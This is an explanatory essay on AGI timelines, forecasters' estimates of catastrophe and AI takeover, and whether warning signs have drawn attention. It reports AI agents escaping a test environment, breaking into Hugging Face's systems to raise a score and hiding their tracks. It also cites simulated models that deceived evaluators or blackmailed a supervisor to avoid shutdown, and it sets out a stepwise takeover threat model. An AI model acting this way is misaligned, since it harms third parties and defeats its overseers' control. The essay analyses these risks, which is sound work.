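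Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Walmart inside a chatbot, had disappointing results, while about half the users of Walmart's own app have tried its built-in assistant. Observer estimates that even if AI stopped improving immediately, businesses and other institutions would need more than a decade to absorb existing systems.

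Kokotajlo could accept all of this and still expect an SAR in 2027, because automating AI research requires only a handful of companies to adopt the technology, and they can do so as soon as they have trained it. Observer also reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether a company can create very capable AI largely inside its own data centers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the knowledge an AI system needs comes from using it in real settings, where mistakes can have serious consequences and feedback is slow. If they are right, thousands of automated researchers would quickly get better at whatever a computer can score, but would have to learn the rest slowly, through real-world use.

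Progress on tasks that aren't scored automatically would help settle this disagreement. By November, no model trained almost entirely on scored tasks had designed an AI evaluation that METR's staff found useful. If such models begin to do so, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gets weaker. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found that performance on real company work was falling further behind the forecasts, and their argument gets stronger if that continues.

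### Can language models do original research?

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text, he argues, and do not form a reliable model of how the world works. He also made a mathematical argument in talks in 2023. If each word a model writes has a chance *e* of taking its answer irreversibly off course, then

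chance of staying on course for *n* words = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each word has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 10,000-word answer will almost always contain at least one.

The formula is correct, but it assumes the model can't recover from an error. Coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and try again. Time horizons have grown from minutes to about a work week, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed rate of fatal errors. One OpenAI result still fits LeCun's concern, since the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research barely grew between March and October.

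Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller and dismissed it as science fiction, according to tportal's Croatian news report *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*. His older and more substantial objection is that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training data but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If he is right, this weakness should matter especially in research, because researchers look for things nobody has found yet.

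The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on AI's research taste continuing to improve on such problems. Halstead cites early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI on research decisions whose outcomes it can check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on these tests. Checkable decisions are probably easier, so this result supports the forecast but doesn't resolve Marcus's objection.

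Better evidence would be who comes up with the main ideas in new models, and at OpenAI it is still mostly people. A company could test agents by letting them choose all the experiments on one research project for three months, giving a human team the same computing budget, and comparing the results. If the agents repeatedly did better on new problems, Marcus would be wrong about the ability that matters most for an SAR. If they kept doing worse, automated coding could still be very useful, but the company would still need its researchers.

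Even if LeCun is right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, the danger could still come fairly soon. He thinks a different design could reach that level, and AI that writes code and runs experiments might help people find that design.

### Is progress about to become too expensive?

The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether companies can afford to sustain recent progress for much longer. His 2025 essays examined *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Companies expanded this kind of training very quickly, and he argued that doing so was cheap only because they had started with so little of it.

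Suppose that reinforcement learning uses 1 unit of computing out of a total of 100. Expanding it tenfold raises the total to 109, a second tenfold expansion raises it to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099. The first two expansions together only double the total, but the third multiplies it by more than five. Reinforcement learning that starts from a low baseline can therefore grow quickly with relatively little extra computing, but only for a period that ends abruptly.

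METR's findings count against the simplest version of this argument, because METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. The high cost of computing could still slow the work that AI is speeding up. If AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7 but spending limits cut the underlying pace in half, progress would be 0.85 times as fast as before.

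Ord and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much of the recent pace would last if computing grew more slowly. Halstead sees uncertainty in both directions. He expects companies to invest more than the model assumes, but he also mentions a rumor that they had built up unused gains from initial training, which could make 2026 unusually fast. In the first year that leading companies' training computation grows much more slowly than before, their ECI scores will help test these views. If the scores keep rising at the new rate, research is driving most of the progress, but if they rise more slowly too, Ord's explanation looks better.

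### How strong is the feedback?

Even if AI becomes an excellent researcher, an intelligence explosion requires its contribution to research to grow faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and each later doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. Doublings will then come faster only if each one more than doubles the amount of research that AI and people can do per month.

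| Research output grows with each doubling by | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 20% less time than the last | 2.2 years |
| 2 times | The same time | 5 years |
| 1.6 times | 25% more time than the last | 16.6 years |

All three cases begin with the same six-month doubling, so an outside observer could not tell them apart at first. One reason research output might grow slowly is that computing power for experiments is limited, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting.

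In METR's assessment, Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk found that AI's contribution at Anthropic was growing, and they found no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months. This doesn't establish which row of the table is correct, because progress can continue for a year in every row.

The strength of the feedback matters less for the SAR's date than for how soon superintelligence follows. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line gives an SAR in 2027 without any further acceleration. Someone who expects weak feedback might accept that date and still expect superintelligence to take several more years. Davidson's model gives about a year, but only by assuming that the feedback is strong enough.

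A second assessment by METR would help distinguish these possibilities. If by mid-2027 Anthropic's models were improving three or four times as fast as they were before October 2025, with little change in hiring or computing power, the case for strong feedback would be much better. If the speed-up stayed near twofold while AI took over more of the research, the remaining problems would probably be getting harder about as fast as AI was getting better at solving them.

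## When do forecasters expect serious harm or loss of control?

Most people who forecast a date for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) give no date for the harm that might follow. Those who do forecast harm usually give the chance that it will happen within some period. Their estimates for the years up to 2030 range from one in ten thousand to one in two. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people forecasting different disasters.

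### A tournament and a panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists in threats to humanity estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change one another's minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports that the forecasters gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century. It also cites tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as one that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. The tournament took place the year before OpenAI released GPT-4.

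Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold for catastrophe in their own study. An outcome was catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused comparable harm that has no price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. For this Delphi study, they questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the panelists saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

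The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, where governments and organizations take no new measures against AI risks. Assuming they instead make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the panel put only five risks above 10%, but none below 5%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
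| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stay above 10% are environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. The panel thought that sensible measures would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by almost half and the risk from competition by more than half. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those measures vague, so one panelist may have imagined mandatory testing and another a voluntary code.

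It is tempting to combine the 18 risks. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe. They did not ask about the combined probability, and the categories overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. The combined chance must be at least 21.5%, the highest for any single category, but the study did not measure how much higher it is.

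The financial threshold probably accounts for some of the high figures. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the harms on their list already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Damage of $10 billion has to double only 3.3 times to reach the new threshold, which can be met without any deaths.

The choice of panelists may also have raised the figures. Many people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are already worried about it, and each panelist rated only risks in their own field, where they may worry most. The results are averages, which a few very high answers can raise, and only 34 people answered for some risks. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher chance than superforecasters do. The panel's highest figure is about 60 times the highest tournament estimate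 for 2030, but this is weak evidence of how much opinion changed after 2022, because the tournament's death threshold for a catastrophe was 800 times the panel's.

### Christiano's warning

In September 2026, the month he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, Paul Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control of AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. He wrote at the time that there was a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026.

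On November 9, in the first of three public lectures in Toronto, Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risk" within six to 12 months. Wiblin (2026) published a transcript in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems with their own goals deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who tries to stop them as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it.

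He told the audience that nobody has a quantitative model of this risk or a set of similar past events to compare it with, so any number is someone's opinion. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. He hoped the real chance was much lower because he did not expect people to go that fast.

Christiano also said that AI was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This means that AI is more likely to kill them than any other single cause, which can be true even if most of them will probably die of something else. He gave no date for this.

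His near-term window varied a little. In the second lecture he spoke of material risk within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying on the podcast later that month that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead.

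The increase from September may be smaller than it seems. In terms of ratios, anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so his earlier 4% would also fit. Infobae reports that his confidence that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, although he described the data as low-confidence. That change alone would raise a 4% risk to only a little over 5%. To reach 10%, he must also have come to expect the acceleration sooner or to think it would go worse.

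The evidence he gave for changing his mind was mostly about capability. He cited METR's assessment of Anthropic, AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. The share of those jobs that AI systems did acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. These results make it more likely that powerful systems will exist soon, but they don't show what such systems would do.

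Mother Jones calls the idea of AI overthrowing a government by May 2027 an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are a few years away. It also notes that Christiano and Ajeya Cotra are married. Both are careful forecasters, but their agreement should count for less than agreement between two people who had never discussed the subject.

### Hinton, Hubinger and Jurkovic

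Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern neural networks, introduced Christiano's lectures. He had been warning that AI might become smarter than people within ten years, but now he was hearing that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which he called "terrifying" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026). He planned to pass the warning on to European Union leaders in Dublin two days later.

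Hinton's ten-year estimate was for a capability, so he did not shorten a takeover forecast from ten years to 18 months. He puts the chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, and people usually quote that figure without a date. Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia for decades, dismissed a 10% figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science". Christiano would partly agree, since he thinks every such number is subjective. But the lack of a good model is no reason to prefer a low number to a high one.

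In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the limits of AI safety measures, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hinton said that 10% over that period was not unreasonable, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, gives the highest of these estimates, about even odds that AI will destroy or disempower humanity by the end of 2030 if nobody slows its development. On November 26 he published an open letter to his family and friends. A1.ro's *Un cercetător avertizează că 2027 ar putea aduce o criză mai gravă* (2026) reports that he fears a crisis in 2027 worse than the Covid pandemic and advised them to keep some cash and two weeks of food and water at home.

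Such supplies would help if hackers shut down banks or the power grid, but would be little use against a takeover. Sakshi Post's *AI's Rapid Growth Raises Fears Over Jobs, Safety and Humanity's Future* lists attacks on infrastructure among his worries, along with criminals making biological weapons and governments giving machines too much control over decisions. His advice therefore makes most sense as preparation for smaller disasters that could come first.

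### What is the risk per year?

A chance of 50% by 2030 and a chance of 10% within a decade are hard to compare directly. If the risk is the same every year, a simple formula converts both to a yearly figure:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

P is the chance over the whole period and n is the number of years. Humanity gets through the period safely only if it gets through every year, so the yearly chance of safety, multiplied by itself n times, must equal 1 − P. For Jurkovic's even odds over four years,

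1 − 0.5^(1/4) = 0.16,

or about 16% a year. A 10% chance over five years comes to about 2% a year.

| Forecaster | Harm | Condition | Chance | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | AI causes human extinction | – | About 3% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| Forecasting tournaments | AI kills 800 million people | – | 0.01–0.35% by 2030 | 0.001–0.04% |
| Delphi panel, highest risk | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | No new measures | 21.5% in five years | 4.7% |
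| Delphi panel, highest risk | The same | Pragmatic measures | 12% in five years | 2.5% |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | – | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | – | 15% in three years | 5.3% |
| Christiano, November | Loss of control | Allows for some precautions | About 10% in one year | About 10% |
| Jurkovic | Destruction or disempowerment | No slowdown | About 50% in four years | 16% |

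If a risk counts as serious once it passes 1% a year, most of these estimates imply that AI risk is already serious or will be within a few years. The tournament figures are at least 25 times lower than that threshold.

The yearly figures are averages, and forecasters who expect AI to keep improving probably think the risk is rising. Christiano's September estimates of 4% in the first year and 15% over three years imply this, because the second and third years must average about 5.9% each. Jurkovic could reach even odds with yearly risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 27%, which would make his first-year estimate half of Christiano's.

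Extending a yearly figure far into the future would also be a mistake. Christiano is mainly worried about the transition to AI that is much more capable than people, and the yearly risk might fall sharply if humanity got through that transition safely. He did not forecast a 10% risk every year for ten years, which would add up to about 65%.

#### Different harms

The figures in the table are also for different events. An AI takeover might not kill everyone, so takeover is at least as likely as extinction by takeover. If one takeover in ten led to extinction, a 10% yearly risk of takeover would mean a 1% yearly risk of extinction. In that case, Christiano and Hubinger could hold much the same view despite giving different figures.

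Christiano gives a higher number for a broader harm. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year, AI systems with the wrong goals would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved, or suffering the side effects of a conflict with AI. This is consistent with a 10% chance of takeover, since an AI system could do enormous damage in a failed attempt. A headline about death or enslavement would make the estimate sound closer to a forecast of extinction than it is.

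#### Different conditions

Jurkovic assumes that nobody slows down, while Christiano's 10% allows for some chance that developers do. Suppose Jurkovic also saw an even chance of a serious slowdown, and thought it would cut the risk by 2030 to 10%. His overall estimate would then be

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30,

which is about 8.5% a year and slightly below Christiano's. Those extra numbers are invented, but they show how a forecaster with a much higher number in the table need not be more pessimistic about what will actually happen.

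A slowdown might also reduce the risk less than people hope. Christiano worries that if a company built a dangerous system and held it back, someone would probably steal the system or the methods behind it. Mowshowitz adds that the company would then be in a close race with a rival even less able to proceed safely. Better security would therefore make a slowdown more useful.

### From a capable system to a catastrophe

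A date for capable AI becomes a date for harm only after several further steps. Christiano set most of them out in his September statement and in the lectures:

1. AI systems take over AI research. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reports that OpenAI expected to have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, while Christiano's own range ran from several months to several years.
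2. Research speeds up so much that six months bring more improvement in algorithms than the near-decade since the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The result could be superintelligence.
3. Developers train these systems to get high scores, and the systems learn to cheat, hide what they are doing and seek power because that helps them score well.
4. People notice too late or cannot bring themselves to stop.
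5. The systems defeat any attempt to regain control, using hacking, persuasion, robots or new weapons.

Christiano gave a number for the first two steps together. On the podcast he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. Combining this with his coin flip for the fastest path gives

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6,

or about 17%. This fits his remark that the risk at full speed is significantly more than 10%. He didn't do this calculation himself, and the coin flip has no deadline, so the match is only a rough check that his numbers are consistent.

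#### How long is the delay?

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, AI becomes superhuman in 2027 but does not kill people until mid-2030, when it releases biological weapons in major cities. Cityview's *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025) quotes the scenario's description of the period in between, when people know that the AI systems could easily overpower them but trust the systems more with each quiet week. The point of no return therefore passes well before anyone sees harm. Antena 3's later article *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which draws on The Guardian, gives a different date for the killing, by the mid-2030s.

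Christiano thinks people could lose control while the systems are still improving, which would shorten the delay to months. Mother Jones reports that Cotra similarly expects the systems produced by the research feedback loop to be able to develop new weapons "very quickly".

Other harms would take longer because they depend on many people using AI. *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. It gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of reaching that ability, and a 50% chance within ten. Adding the two medians gives roughly 2044, which is a reasonable estimate for mass unemployment. A new disease or an attack on the power grid could happen long before most offices had changed how they work, because it needs only one capable system or one person misusing it.

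Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, argues that the "enormous inertia" of the real world will delay complete social change. He also thinks AI would need many more practical skills for events to unfold as they do in *AI 2027*. The argument about inertia applies mainly to unemployment and other harms that require AI to be widely used. The lack of practical skills is a stronger objection to an early takeover, because an AI system would need those skills to run the world.

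#### Where critics reject the argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if this trend continues, AI will eventually surpass people.

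Alexander's reply counters the claim that AI cannot become smarter than people, but it does not fully answer the point about experiments. A brilliant system might still need months of laboratory work to develop a new weapon, which would give people time to notice. Hacking would require less of this work, because the system could test most of its ideas on a computer. Pinker's argument is therefore a better reason to expect some harms later than to rule them all out.

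Gary Marcus accepts that AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but sees no credible way for it to cause extinction soon. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he complains that the AI 2027 story relies on vivid writing instead of evidence, and simply asserts that superhuman AI will have a greater effect than the Industrial Revolution. This is a fair criticism of the story as evidence for a date, but it mostly doesn't affect Christiano's argument from training methods. Marcus could also agree with much of the Delphi panel, because a million deaths from a biological weapon would be catastrophic by the panel's definition but still very far from extinction.

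In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Christiano fears that a similar incident with a much more capable model could be hard to recover from. Even people who share his worries question whether one incident would grow into a takeover.

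Mowshowitz thinks many people would doubt this claim, and he describes several ways the attack might end. The system might stop once it had its high score, or because going further seemed too risky. People might also notice in time to undo the damage. He still considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027.

Developers could test part of this disagreement before building much more capable systems. They could let agents in a sealed simulation gain control of their own scoring, then record how often the agents stop there and how often they try to secure that control against people. If most tried to secure it, Christiano's third step would be much harder to dispute. If they almost always stopped, his estimate should fall, although agents that suspected a test might behave better than they would in the real world.

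## Have the risks become visible, and has attention followed?

The attack on Hugging Face alarmed Christiano more than it did most people who read about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted this kind of disagreement in 2017, arguing that no event would convince everyone at once that it was time to act, however close dangerous AI came. The incidents since mid-2025, and the reactions to them, partly test that prediction.

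### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm and mistakes the others' calm for a sign of safety.

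Smoke is stronger evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. People still leave when an alarm rings because it creates *common knowledge*. Everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky's essay argues that there will be signs of AGI's approach, but none that creates this common knowledge. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

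Even the people building a technology often can't tell how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first one. Anyone outside the leading project knows even less, so a feeling that the breakthrough is far off is poor evidence that it is.

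Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky estimated that by 2017 one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier. But leading researchers always work on whatever is still hard, so their jobs never start to feel easy. People can also explain away any single achievement. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, most people concluded that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

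Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off. After a silence, two of them suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%. That was still below 80%, but experts who hesitate to say what AI will be unable to do in two years have little basis for confidence about what it will be unable to do in ten years.

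A reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 comes up, so even someone with perfectly accurate beliefs gets no warning. The analogy doesn't quite fit AI forecasts, because in the AI Impacts surveys the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell by more than half between 2016 and 2024. Researchers seem to learn something as the field advances.

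### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace, who leads those surveys, doubts that alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger. But in a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people stayed in the room with actors who ignored a ringing fire alarm. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant. By some accounts, they had been reluctant to leave before finishing their meals or paying.

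Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person goes to look, and concern either builds or fades. She gives the ozone layer as an example. A few scientists worried first, the US National Academy of Sciences backed their theory in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about experiments that combine DNA from different organisms grew in a similar way, and some scientists opposed precautions until the end.

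She also points out that the people who build fire alarms decide in advance how much smoke should set one off, and that someone else has the authority to order everybody out. People can write such a rule long before any fire without looking frightened. She thinks Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like an alarm than the victory of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because Hawking took responsibility for the judgment.

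Grace's examples are good evidence that people can act without an alarm, but concern that grows gradually still has to grow fast enough. The ozone layer thinned over decades, and scientists could measure it. If concern about AI takes ten years to build and the systems go from manageable to uncontrollable in two years, governments will act too late even though nobody was paralyzed. Alarms may also be rare only because nobody has paid to build them, so their rarity doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

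### Warning shots and waking up

Many people who expect gradual progress hope for warning shots. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* describes an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. A typical fire alarm would be an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if everyone had agreed beforehand that this meant general human-level reasoning would soon follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025, but there had been no such agreement, and most people carried on as before.

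The case for expecting warning shots is that weaker systems will fail before stronger ones succeed. Suppose there are ten generations of models between the first that might try to escape control and the first that could do it permanently, and each generation has a 20% chance of causing a public incident. The chance of at least one incident is then

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

With only two generations in between, the chance falls to 36%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who expect a fast intelligence explosion also expect fewer warnings. Larger jumps between models leave fewer models that are dangerous enough to cause alarm but too weak to win.

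A warning shot also has to change what people do, and Yudkowsky doubts that it would. He cites what he calls the law of continued failure, which holds that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number will not become careful after thieves expose a hundred million of those numbers. He reasons that an institution able to respond well to a warning would mostly have prepared without one.

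Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's approach, includes a different kind of awakening. Spending on AI grows at a moderate pace until AI can do a certain share of the economy's cognitive work, which the forecaster chooses. Investors and governments then realize what the technology is worth, and spending on chips, research and training grows much faster. This is a reasonable simplification for estimating how quickly AI will improve. But the investors and governments in the model are responding to an opportunity, so their attention brings dangerous capabilities closer. The world could "take AI seriously" in this sense years before it takes any interest in safety.

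### Danger thresholds

Several AI companies have built something close to the alarms Grace describes. They publish lists of abilities that would make a model dangerous, along with the safeguards they will add when a model has them. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" for a model that could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier and "Critical" for one that could create new ways.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated a model as High for biological and chemical risks for the first time. It had no definite evidence that the model could help someone with only basic training cause severe harm, but it couldn't rule that out. It first took the same precaution for cyberattacks in February 2026. In September 2026 it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the higher Critical level for cyberattacks.

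These declarations are evidence that some AI risks were already becoming serious in 2025, at least in the view of a company with a commercial reason to say otherwise. But they have not worked as public alarms. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and announces the result. It also plans to respond by adding safeguards and restricting access itself, so nobody outside the company has to act. Grace suspects that people leave a building when an alarm sounds largely because someone in authority will be angry if they stay, and no such authority enforces these thresholds.

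A precautionary declaration is also easy to dispute, because "we cannot rule it out" may mean either that a model is dangerous or that the tests are not good enough to tell. Yudkowsky predicted that the signs would always be arguable, and that prediction has held so far.

### Spies and escaped agents

The first widely reported incident involved people misusing AI. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations, which succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Some security researchers doubted that the AI had acted so independently and complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check its claims.

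The incidents of 2026 are harder to attribute to anyone's bad intentions. In July two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI had not asked them to attack anyone, and they damaged Hugging Face's security while trying to score well on a test. NDTV's *How AI Went From Hallucianating To Threatening Humanity* describes the agents taking control of servers and trying to hide what they had done. It also reports that models at other companies had escaped tests and hacked websites.

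Researchers had already seen models deceive evaluators, or try to blackmail an invented supervisor to avoid being shut down. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington state public affairs broadcaster TVW, notes that these cases came from controlled simulations. Because the Hugging Face case involved real servers, a skeptic can't say that the models were playing along with a story, as one could about the simulations.

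If a risk becomes visible when the public sees harm or near-harm, AI-assisted hacking became visible in November 2025, and loss of control became visible in a mild and temporary form in July 2026. The worst outcomes that forecasters fear have not become visible. NDTV found no major case of AI intentionally harming people, and the biology thresholds are based on tests, not on any known attack. People who wait to see each danger for themselves will get no further warning about some of them.

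A reader of Yudkowsky's essay had suggested that an "AI Chernobyl" might change public attitudes. Hinton called the July breach a "little Chernobyl", according to NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). The word "little" fits because the breach killed nobody and most people never noticed any effect on their own lives.

### Who signs the letters

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for research on keeping AI beneficial. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, and Musk gave $10 million for the research. In March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the institute published a second letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful. No leading company announced one. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and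 Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

All 1,171 signatories of the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) worked for leading AI companies. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that no company or country could risk slowing down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown did not exist.

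One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Yudkowsky thought nothing would establish common knowledge of this kind. When a thousand colleagues have signed a letter, it is less embarrassing for the next one to sign, and Grace expects concern to spread in this way.

Yudkowsky also predicted that, when AGI was nearly ready, the heads of major AI laboratories would still be writing articles about how foolish it was to worry. This has turned out mostly wrong. In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk all publicly supported slowing down. Yann LeCun, who no longer runs Meta's AI research, fits the prediction better. TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". If AGI is still some way off, as Yudkowsky could argue,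 then the leaders became concerned earlier than he expected.

Their warnings have also become a subject of dispute. In late September, Olson reported in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (2026) that leading AI scientists thought the world was unprepared for an intelligence explosion. On November 18, prominent critics signed a statement against Anthropic, the company that had called most loudly for restraint (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

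### What the public and researchers think

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans worried about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and then stayed flat for two years. AI kept improving over those two years, with METR's 50% time horizon rising about 34-fold between GPT-4 and o3. Pew asks about AI in daily life, so people may have been thinking of jobs and fake videos. Still, the surveys are good evidence that the public responded to a product they could try themselves but not to later gains they could not easily see.

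Pew's 2025 survey came before the espionage campaign and the break-ins, and a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC came after them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% in the later poll said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave promoting innovation that much importance, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. A single poll can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

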